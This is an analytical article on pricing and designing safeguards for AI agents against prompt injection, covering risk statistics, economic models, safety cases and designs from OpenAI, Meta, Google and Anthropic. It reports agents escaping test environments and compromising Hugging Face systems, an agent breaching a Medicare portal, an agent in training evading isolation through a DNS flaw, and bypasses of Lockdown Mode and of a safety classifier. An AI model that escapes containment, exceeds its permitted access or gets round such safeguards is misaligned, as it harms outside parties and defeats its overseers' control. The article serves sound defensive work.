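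However, a low success rate can easily produce no successes in a test of this size. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − s)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of s at which that chance falls to 5%:

s_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 720, the bound is about 0.4%. At that rate, the email agent would have an incident every two and a half months.

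Even this bound is too low, because the 720 attempts were not independent. They consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each, and an attack that fails once will probably fail again in the same scenario. If all ten runs always gave the same result, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the bound would be 4.1%. For cases in between, survey statisticians use an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

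Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 195 independent ones, and the bound is 1.5%. The developer can't estimate ρ from a test without successes, so they have to use tests on a weaker agent. Adding new scenarios would usually give the developer more information than repeating old ones.

All these bounds also assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately built attacks on coding agents to find where the same classifier fails. The classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic writes that the feature "does not eliminate risk".

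An upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, so it shouldn't be used as an average. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple central estimate by adding one success and one failure to the results. The estimate is 1/722, or about 0.14%, if the attempts were independent, and 1/74, or about 1.4%, if there were really only 72. The break-even loss is about $217,000 in the first case and $22,000 in the second. The rule initially treats every success rate as equally likely, so it probably overestimates how often attacks succeed against a good safeguard. Anthropic reports an average success rate of 0.09% for its latest models without the classifier, close to the invented 0.1%.

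### How small rates compound

The chance that at least one of n independent attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With 100 attacks a month and a success rate of 0.1%, that is 9.5% in a month and 70% in a year. The table shows the email agent at several success rates:

| Success rate | Incidents per month | Chance of at least one in a year | Break-even loss per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 11% | $3,000,000 |
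| 0.1% | 0.1 | 70% | $300,000 |
| 0.4% (bound for 720 independent attempts) | 0.4 | 99% | $75,000 |
| 4.1% (bound for 72) | 4.1 | Nearly 100% | $7,300 |

A developer that has seen no successful attacks could be in any of these rows. It should next get a better estimate of the attack success rate, because a tenfold error in that rate matters more than any likely error in the price of a failed task.

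Real attacks aren't independent either. An attacker who finds wording that works can send it to every customer on the same day, so a year may bring no incidents or several hundred. Clustering doesn't change the long-run average number of incidents if the average success rate is the same, but it makes ruinous months more likely. The share of tasks that attackers target can also change. If a successful theft attracts imitators and that share rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the break-even loss falls from $300,000 to $30,000.

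### The Gordon-Loeb model

The standard economic model of security spending comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's 2002 paper *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm faces a possible loss L and a probability v of a breach if it spends nothing extra. Spending z lowers that probability to S(z), so the net benefit is

(v − S(z)) × L − z

The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of S, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss vL. Later researchers found other forms of S for which a firm should spend more than that.

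Suppose the email agent's expected loss is $100,000 a month without a classifier, and spending z dollars on classifiers divides that loss by 1 + z/25,000. The first $25,000 saves $50,000 by halving the loss. Another $25,000 would save only about $17,000 more, so the developer should stop at $25,000. It then pays $25,000 for classifiers and expects to lose $50,000 to attacks, for a total of $75,000.

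A developer shouldn't apply the 37% figure to a provable guarantee. The figure is based on spending with smoothly diminishing returns, whereas a guarantee is closer to a single purchase that reduces the covered risk to zero if its assumptions hold. In this example, adding a perfect guarantee to the classifiers is worth up to $50,000 a month, which is all of the remaining loss. If the guarantee could replace the classifiers, it would be worth up to $75,000 a month.

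### When a more capable agent earns less

Gordon and Loeb take the firm's technology as given, so the firm chooses only how much to spend on protecting it. Choi lets the firm also choose how widely to use AI, because an agent with access to more systems gives attackers more ways in and can do more damage. Profit in this model is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here α is how widely the firm deploys AI, d is its security spending, θ is the AI's capability, μ is the organisation's readiness to use it, and λ is the severity of a breach. The first two terms are the productivity gain minus the rising cost of reorganising work. The fraction α/(α + d) is the probability of a breach, and λαθ is the resulting damage. Damage grows with θ because Choi assumes firms give more capable systems more data and authority.

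The firm's best choice follows in two steps:

1. For any level of deployment, the best security spending is d = α(√(λθ) − 1), provided that λθ is at least 1.
2. Putting this back into the profit formula gives a best deployment of α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), as long as that is positive.

A small increase in θ changes the best deployment by 1 − √(λ/θ) times as much. This is negative whenever θ is less than λ, so in that range better AI leads the firm to deploy less of it. The following figures use invented values, with μ = 5 throughout:

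| Capability θ | Breach severity λ | Best deployment | Security spending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 15.3 |

In the first three rows, profit falls and then recovers as capability rises. The last row represents a firm that starts with capability 4 and severity 4, then adopts a guarantee that cuts capability by a quarter and severity by three quarters. Its profit rises from 2 to 15.3 because it can now profitably use the agent in many more places. A developer that measures only failed tasks would miss this benefit, since customers may give a guaranteed agent access to mailboxes and payment systems that they would not open to an ordinary one.

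The model is not based on data, and in this example the firm gives up only capability to reduce severity. It also leaves out the obvious option of keeping the stronger AI model and giving it fewer permissions. Choi acknowledges that the paradox weakens or disappears once a firm can separate capability from authority. Information-flow control can do this, and so can ordinary access limits, which are probably cheaper. Developers should credit the guarantee only with the access that customers would refuse to give an agent that had sensible permissions and a good classifier but no guarantee.

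### Who bears the loss

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November report in the magazine Information Age, the government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

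Some of the resulting losses fall on OpenAI, which has to investigate, repair its controls and deal with a government that now wants tighter rules. Others fall on people who had no say in how the company ran its agents. Australian officials have to secure the portal and work out what happened, three months late, and patients may trust the scheme less. An estimate of L based only on direct damage would be small and would leave out most of what made the incident serious.

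The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment had a similar split. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its work and wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, and its account of the delays doesn't include Hugging Face's costs.

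Lawsuits can make the developer bear some of the outsiders' losses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments. But the state seeks a court order requiring safeguards, which wouldn't by itself compensate anyone.

For the email agent, suppose an incident costs $400,000 in total, of which the developer pays $100,000. The guarantee is worth having when everyone's losses are counted, because it prevents $40,000 of harm a month and costs $30,000. Only $10,000 of that harm would have been the developer's loss. The developer may also bear only part of the guarantee's price. It pays $5,000 a month for the extra tokens, while customers bear the other $25,000, which is the cost of failed tasks minus the savings from avoided approvals. If customers then pay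 less for the agent or leave, the developer bears some of that $25,000 as lost revenue.

A comparison makes sense if it counts both costs and benefits for everyone, or both for the developer alone. Comparing the tasks customers lose with only the legal bills the developer avoids makes almost any guarantee look too expensive. Competition can also push a developer to ignore losses it doesn't have to pay for.

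### Three decision rules

Developers who agree on the figures can still reach different decisions because they use different rules. Under the simplest rule, expected value, a developer adopts the guarantee if the average harm it prevents exceeds its price. If an incident costs $200,000, the guarantee prevents an average of $20,000 of harm each month and costs $30,000, so the developer should rely on the classifier instead.

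A fixed risk limit does not take the price into account. Suppose the developer will accept at most a 1% chance of an incident per year. If 0.1% of attacks get past the classifier, the chance is 70%, far above the limit. To meet the limit, the classifier could let through no more than about one attack in 119,000. Demonstrating that by testing would take about 360,000 independent attacks without a success, so in practice a strict limit may require either a guarantee or the removal of the feature. Kolluri and colleagues similarly write that security-critical applications can't rely entirely on probabilistic defences.

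This rule can require spending far out of proportion to the harm prevented. It would require the guarantee even if it cost $30 per task, or if each leak cost only $100. The rule's strictness also depends on what the limit applies to. A company with 100 times as many tasks would need a far lower attack success rate to meet the same yearly limit, even though its size doesn't increase the risk to each customer.

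British safety law offers a compromise by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that this means weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it. An employer can refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The law concerns people's health and safety, so applying it to leaked emails is an analogy.

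The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, doesn't set a single number for gross disproportion, but its guidance mentions starting points from an inquiry into a nuclear power station: costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. The email developer would have to adopt the guarantee if an incident cost more than $150,000 with a factor of two, or more than $30,000 with a factor of ten. At $200,000 per incident, the guarantee costs 1.5 times the harm it prevents, so the developer would have to adopt it with either factor.

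One justification for such a factor is that the employer keeps the money it saves while somebody else faces the danger. The factor also allows for underestimated risks. Its size is still a judgement, and a developer that sets its own factor can choose one that produces the result it wants. The regulator combines the rule with fixed limits, above which risks are unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce them and below which they need little further analysis.

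Suppose the same guarantee would also prevent a rare catastrophe, such as an agent with administrator access destroying the records of thousands of companies. The loss would be $10 billion, and informed guesses of its probability range from one in a million to one in 1,000 per year. The expected loss is therefore between $10,000 and $10 million a year. The guarantee costs $360,000 a year, which falls within that range, so expected value doesn't show whether the guarantee is worth its price.

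The developer can still calculate the annual probability of a catastrophe at which the guarantee breaks even, which is $360,000 / $10 billion, or about one in 28,000. Experts who can't agree on an estimate may be able to agree on whether the risk is higher than that. Ruling out a risk of that size at 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 83,000 years of operation without a catastrophe.

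The table compares the rules in the two cases:

| Rule | Email leaks at $200,000 each | Catastrophe of unknown probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Don't adopt | Adopt if the yearly probability is above about 1 in 28,000 |
| Fixed limit | Adopt if the limit is 1% a year | Depends on who has to prove that the risk is below the limit |
| Gross disproportion | Adopt with a factor of two | With a factor of ten, adopt if the probability is above about 1 in 280,000 |

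For the catastrophe, who bears the burden of proof matters more than the exact risk limit, because testing can't show whether the risk is acceptable or too high. If the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable, it needs the guarantee or a narrower product. If critics have to show that the risk is too high, the developer releases the agent without the guarantee.

Limited liability also distorts the calculation. A company that can lose at most $1 billion will find the guarantee worthwhile only if the probability of the loss is above about one in 2,800, even though the total loss to everyone would be $10 billion. An expected-value test seems reasonable for frequent, moderate leaks whose victims the developer compensates. Placing the burden of proof on the developer is easier to defend for rare disasters that would mostly hurt outsiders. That burden should still come with a plausible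 range of probabilities, because without one, a large enough imagined loss would justify any price.

### Microsoft's draft code and OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models, in a story Deccan Chronicle ran as *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

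Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as the education magazine THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model that can't finish a task within the rules must fail it instead of finding a way around them, and no number of completed tasks can justify a violation.

Training a model to follow such a code would still be a probabilistic safeguard. Microsoft's deterministic safeguard, FIDES, is optional for other developers. That is consistent with the code, because a company can set an absolute priority for its own models and let customers judge the risks of their own applications. But the code alone doesn't determine how much capability a Microsoft customer should give up for a guarantee.

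OpenAI has moved towards safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts, which the email developer could fill in as follows:

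- Objectives: the chance that a hijacked agent sends private data to an outsider is below 1% a year.
- Arguments: untrusted text can't trigger a message if the labels are right, and the labels are right often enough to meet the objective.
- Evidence: the proof, an audit of the labels, and attacks on the finished system.
- Scope: one agent working with one company's mail, without shared calendars or other agents.

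The proof gives very strong support to the first argument but none to the second, so a reviewer can see where more evidence is needed. None of the four parts includes the price, so the developer has to consider it when choosing the objective. A safety case can be sound even if its objective is weak.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. But it says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company now applies this approach from training to release. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees can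 use the model for ordinary work, and another before the public can use it. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards, and had accepted that stricter evidence slows releases.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to the fixed risk limit, although it states the limit in words. OpenAI doesn't deploy models with certain dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders can't tell from the framework what probability of harm OpenAI would accept, or how long a delay it would consider too expensive.

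OpenAI also now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, giving up some capability for a control that is meant to be deterministic. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring.

The isolation has already failed once because of a configuration error. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. A developer that prices a guarantee should also budget for such repairs, because a failed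 assumption may both cause an incident and put the system out of use.

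## Apply the guarantee only where failure is costly

Applying the guarantee to every task of the hypothetical email agent costs $30,000 a month and prevents $20,000 of harm if a leak costs $200,000. But the harm is probably spread unevenly across tasks. Suppose that 10% of the tasks involve payments or confidential mail to outsiders, and that these tasks account for 80% of the expected harm. Failing one of these tasks also costs more, so the guarantee costs $0.90 on each of them. Protecting only those 10,000 tasks costs $9,000 a month and prevents $16,000 of harm. Protecting the other 90,000 would cost $21,000 and prevent $4,000, so the developer should apply the guarantee only to the first group.

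Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that developers may get most of the available safety benefit by reserving costly, specialised agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. The extra money could pay for more checking while the agent works, or for a slower but more transparent model. Gooen is replying to the common objection that competitors will undercut any lab that pays for expensive safety measures, which usually assumes that the lab pays on every action.

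### The arithmetic

Let f be the share of the normal running cost that comes from the protected actions, and let m be the factor by which protection multiplies their cost. The total cost then rises by

f × (m − 1)

| Share protected | Cost × 2 | Cost × 10 | Cost × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 0.8% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 79% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 990% |

In Gooen's example, 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much, which raises the total cost by about 10%. If 1% of actions cost that much, the total would roughly double. "Fewer than 1% of tasks" is therefore too loose a condition for a hundredfold cost, though it is enough for a tenfold one. The overall completion rate falls in proportion to the share of tasks the design handles. If a design's completion rate is 15 percentage points lower and the developer uses it for 1% of tasks, the overall rate drops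 by 0.15 points.

The share must be measured by computing used, not by the number of actions. If 0.1% of actions are risky but each normally uses ten times as much computing as the average harmless one, they account for about 1% of all computing, and a hundredfold increase in their computing again roughly doubles the total.

The 0.8% row comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls by agents run by Anthropic's customers and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This supports the idea that risky actions are rare, but the figure has several weaknesses. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls. Nearly half of them came from software engineering, where agents make long runs of small file edits, so an email agent would probably have a higher share. The 0.8% also includes irreversible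 actions that rarely do much damage, such as sending a meeting reminder.

Anthropic also judged each call separately, but many guarantees have to cover a whole task. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and a task takes 20 calls, as many as 15% of tasks could contain at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992²⁰). The true share is probably lower because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in the same tasks. A developer using FIDES needs the per-task figure because hiding untrusted text affects the agent from its first step.

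### Risky actions must be identifiable

*Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* suggests two ways to separate the risky tasks from the rest. A developer can learn to recognise the risky tasks, some of which are obvious, such as migrating a large company's database. Or it can redesign the work so that few tasks are risky. Companies already do this with money by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and having everyone else submit requests. Gooen accepts that the argument fails if risk is spread widely across tasks, but doesn't expect it to be.

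Using a classifier to pick out the risky actions can add cost and miss some of them. Suppose 0.1% of actions are risky, and a classifier finds all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 1.1% of actions then get the guarantee, at a hundred times the usual cost each, and the total cost is more than double what it would be without the guarantee. The classifier also becomes part of the trusted base, because any risky action it misses runs without the guarantee. An attacker can try to exploit this by writing messages that make a risky task look routine.

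Redesigning the work avoids this problem because ordinary code can check which tool an agent is calling and which account it is using. The email developer could move payments from the general agent to a separate tool with its own checks. The code would not need to determine whether a particular email was suspicious.

### The cheap route must not lead to the same harm

A strict check on sending email does little if the agent can put the same data in a calendar invitation. Attackers will look for such routes, and the developer can estimate how much harm they allow. In the example above, the guarantee prevents $16,000 of harm and costs $9,000. If attackers can still do 44% of that harm through unprotected tasks, the guarantee prevents only about $9,000 of harm, which is about what it costs.

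*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a cooperative agent can leak a sensitive value without any attacker, by carrying it from one tool to another in the course of its job through calls that each look reasonable. An email agent might summarise a confidential thread, save the summary in a project folder and later share the folder with a contractor. Anthropic's count of irreversible calls would include at most the last step, and might leave that out too because the user can stop sharing the folder.

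A developer therefore has to track data through low-stakes actions too, even if it blocks only high-stakes ones. Label checks make this possible because the thread's label would follow the summary into the folder, and carrying labels takes little compute compared with running an isolated second model.

### Three published designs

OpenAI, Meta and Google have each published a way to restrict an agent's capability only in certain situations. None appears to have published how many tasks these restrictions stop the agent from completing for users.

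| Design | Unit that the limits cover | What code can enforce | What depends on a model or a person | Capability given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Lockdown Mode | An account, a role or a chat | No live browsing, and no use of several other network features | Administrators' choice of apps in managed workspaces | Live browsing, web images, deep research, agent mode, file downloads for analysis, network access for code |
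| Meta's Rule of Two | A session | Removal of a tool or data source | Approvals, and decisions about whom to trust | Strangers' messages, private data or free use of outside actions, depending on the product |
| Google's Chrome agent | A browsing task | Limits on sites, once chosen, and fixed lists of sensitive sites | Choice of relevant sites, and vetting of actions | Content from unrelated sites, and unattended sign-ins, purchases and messages |

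### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for ChatGPT's enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and began extending it to personal and self-serve business accounts in June. In this mode, a prompt injection can still reach the model, but the model loses the tools that would send stolen data out. For example, browsing uses stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI says in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) that it turns off some features completely because it can't give strong deterministic guarantees for them.

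The announcement describes the intended users as a small, highly security-conscious group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most people and wants users to decide which network risks to accept. This is a reasonable way to limit the loss of capability, but it limits it by person instead of by action. An executive who turns the mode on to discuss a merger also loses live search when looking for a restaurant. Users with personal accounts can avoid this by turning the mode off for a single chat.

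OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the mode's limits. A prompt injection in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer. Data can still leak through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques, so OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents data theft. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also doesn't change ChatGPT's memory feature. If memory keeps details from a locked chat, a later unlocked chat could presumably use them. That would be an easy way around the restrictions, of the kind a developer needs to look for.

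In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point Research had bypassed the mode through another gap, a weakness in how ChatGPT displays previews of web pages. OpenAI has fixed it. The mode switched off browsing deterministically, but its protection also relied on a display component that few people would have thought to list in the trusted base.

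*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* (Jungco, 2026) reported how many people could turn the mode on, but that number is little help in estimating how many did.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) looks at what an agent can do within one session, meaning the period before it starts again with an empty context. It names three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
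- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session until someone can reliably detect prompt injections. If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously, and its actions need a person's approval or some other reliable check.

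Meta's example is an email agent. Without A, it reads only messages from trusted senders. Without B, it works in a test environment with no real mailbox. Without C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The version without C is the most useful because it can still read and summarise everything. The user notices the restriction only when a message goes to somebody new.

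An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session. It might search the web while it has no access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This lets it use all three kinds of access in one session without creating a complete path from a malicious page to a data leak.

Removing a tool is deterministic, but the rule's other options are not. A trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email, and Meta warns that users may confirm requests blindly. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) called the rule the best practical advice then available, partly because it covers harmful actions as well as data theft. He later added the correction that untrusted input combined with the ability to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and can delete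 pages satisfies the rule, but a malicious comment might still cause it to delete the wrong ones.

On GPT-5, Kolluri and colleagues' plain agent with label checks gained 29 points when it could ask for unlimited approvals. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how much the rule reduces capability. Their policies were different from Meta's, so it only roughly indicates how much a product might depend on human supervision.

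### Chrome's origin sets

An origin is roughly what a browser treats as one website. Browsers normally stop one origin from reading another's data, but an agent that moves between sites can carry data between them. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) described a design that gives each task two sets of origins. The agent can read pages from the read-only set, and can read, click and type on pages from the read-write set. Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including advertisements embedded in a page the agent may read.

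A gating function decides which origins are relevant. It never sees untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly, but it can still misjudge relevance. The guarantee is therefore only that data stays within the chosen origins, whether or not they were the right choice. Chrome also uses a deterministic check to limit URLs written by the model to known public ones, and the agent needs the user's confirmation before it visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. For purchases and messages, Parker wrote only that the agent "will try to pause".

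Google first shipped a simpler version with only the read-write set, because it couldn't find the right balance before seeing how the limits affected users' tasks. The simpler version probably causes fewer interruptions, but it leaves more routes for data to leak. If a task involves n sites and the agent can write to w of them, data can move from one site to another by w × (n − 1) routes. With five sites, there are 4 routes if the agent can write to one site and 20 if it can write to all five.

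Google has since given the agent more to do. Auto browse, the feature that operates websites, launched in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). By July, Google's assistant Gemini Spark could use a person's signed-in accounts through Chrome, but it still needed approval for sensitive actions (Sood, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*, 2026). In August, Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) that Chrome requires explicit approval before any high-stakes action. That is a stronger promise than Parker's, but Berschadski gave no figures for missed actions, interruptions or abandoned tasks.

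The next version may have finer limits. In November, Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026) reported a proposal for restricted sessions in which agents need permission to navigate, click or run scripts. An AI-generated news brief, DoNews' *谷歌拟为AI智能体设浏览器权限边界*, describes it as a prototype that still has trouble recognising what a button such as "delete" does. If that is right, it shows why actions are easier to sort for an email tool with a named "send" function than for an agent that clicks on arbitrary pages.

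ChatGPT Wallet, a newer OpenAI product, avoids that difficulty for one kind of purchase. As described in OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the user reviews the seller, items and total, then approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent never receives the real card number. It can search and compare freely, and the user only has to review and approve the payment. The protection would be incomplete if the agent could also pay with a card already saved on a shop's website.

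### Sorting actions into tiers

Meta's account of agents on its own infrastructure, Meta (2026), comes closest to a working method. It bases each decision on who is acting, what the action is and which asset it affects. Deleting a table of employee records is a high-risk action, for example, while deleting a table of synthetic test data is not. Language models score the risk of actions and assets, and access-control lists then enforce the resulting rules. A developer could adapt this method as follows:

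1. List every action together with the data or account it affects. "Send to a colleague" and "send to an outsider" should be separate entries even if they use the same tool.
2. Estimate the worst plausible loss from each entry, whether anyone could undo it, and who would see the result. A model can suggest scores, but a person should check them before the agent runs. Put any action that nobody has assessed in a strict tier.
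3. For each serious harm, look for sequences of cheaper actions that lead to it. Any session with all three of Meta's properties deserves a search. Then move the action that completes the sequence into a stricter tier, or remove the access that makes it possible.
4. Choose a treatment for each tier, and enforce it in code outside the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a gateway assemble the list of tools from what the task requires, so that the model can't gain access by naming a tool. If the check itself breaks, the gateway should refuse the action.
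5. Run real tasks and record what share of the cost falls in each tier. Put that share into f × (m − 1), price the failed tasks separately, and compare the total with the harm prevented in that tier.
6. Set a ceiling on interruptions. Meta tracks the share of actions that its guardrails block, and the shares of sessions, user requests and users that encounter a guardrail each day. These can differ widely. If code blocks 2% of actions at random, about 64% of sessions with 50 actions will meet at least one block.
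7. Test the limits again whenever a tool changes. Meta proposes regular tests that attempt each forbidden action, and adversarial agents that look for a way around the most important guardrails.

For the email agent, the result might look like this:

| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Search the mailbox, summarise a thread, save a private draft | Labels, logs and a classifier |
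| Limited | Send to a colleague, accept an internal meeting | Only recipients on a list fixed before the agent reads untrusted text |
| Guaranteed | Send to an outsider, share a folder, invite an outside guest, pay a supplier | Two-model design with full label checks, and approval if a check fails |
| Forbidden | Create a forwarding rule, give another agent access | No tool |

The order of the treatments agrees with *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating agents' safeguards. Its proposed scale gives at most 1 point for marking untrusted text, because a model can still follow instructions in marked text. It gives 2 for requiring approval or a list fixed in advance, and 3 only if untrusted text can't choose a consequential action or fill in any part of it.

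A task can turn out to need a stricter tier partway through. If the open agent has read a stranger's email and then needs to pay a supplier, adding label checks at that point would block the payment. The developer can instead start a new session with the guaranteed agent, using the user's original request. The old session should pass on only labelled data, never instructions, or the gap that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents will reappear.

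When interruptions exceed the ceiling, Meta usually replaces a broad guardrail with one that covers fewer actions or assets, or builds a safer tool for agents. The email developer might require approval only for messages to new recipients, instead of for every outside message. That change would allow a leak to an existing contact whose account an attacker controls, so the developer should repeat step 3 before making it. If the guaranteed tier still accounts for a tenth of the cost, a guarantee that makes that tier ten times as expensive would nearly double the total, and the developer needs a cheaper guarantee or a product with fewer powers.

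## Check whether users will keep the guarantee switched on

A guarantee has no effect in sessions where the user has switched it off. Many published designs are optional, and their developers seldom report how many people use them. The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic has offered users strict isolation, manual approval and a classifier, and began making the classifier the default in August 2026.

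### The options in Claude Code

| Option | What happens | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Claude Code asks before most file edits, commands and network requests | Interruptions |
| Sandbox | The operating system confines shell commands to chosen folders and network addresses, so most need no approval | Setup work, and tools that fail inside it |
| Auto mode | A second model, the classifier, reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous | Extra computing, delay and some mistaken blocks |
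| Bypass | Nearly everything runs at once | Almost all protection |

Only the sandbox provides a guarantee. If the operating system works and the settings are right, no command the model runs in the sandbox can write outside the permitted folders or contact an unapproved address. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the sandbox has to limit both files and network access, because an agent with only one of these limits could still do serious damage.

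Claude Code's sandbox guarantees less than a user might assume. According to Anthropic's documentation, it is off by default and applies only to shell commands, not to Claude's own file tools or to connected tool servers. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless someone has set it to refuse. To confine the whole agent, a user has to run it in a container or a virtual machine.

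Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and became generally available in July. Its classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files. This prevents the agent from using its explanations to win approval and keeps hostile text on web pages from reaching the classifier directly. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations with Anthropic's health-privacy settings.

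### Why Anthropic didn't rely on the sandbox

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. According to the documentation, Docker, which programmers use to package and run software, doesn't work inside the sandbox. Most database clients can't connect from inside it either, and the sandbox doesn't run on Windows without a Linux layer.

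A user can exempt a tool that fails in the sandbox, but the tool then runs with the user's full access. Each exemption removes part of the guarantee, and the tools that need one often reach databases and servers. Users can also leave the sandbox off, which takes no work.

The sandbox benefits users who keep it on. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, makes the same point but adds that the protection depends on correct configuration.

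Anthropic chose always-on isolation for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. It reasoned that people who can't read shell commands can't usefully approve them, so the agent's code runs in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the first version of Cowork was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

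The May article describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", so Anthropic hasn't concluded that a classifier is better than isolation. Its choice for Claude Code looks more like a judgement about which protection programmers would tolerate.

### Approval fatigue

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in the spring of 2026, and 97% according to Anthropic's August figures. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have it, because a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when a question seems worth their time.

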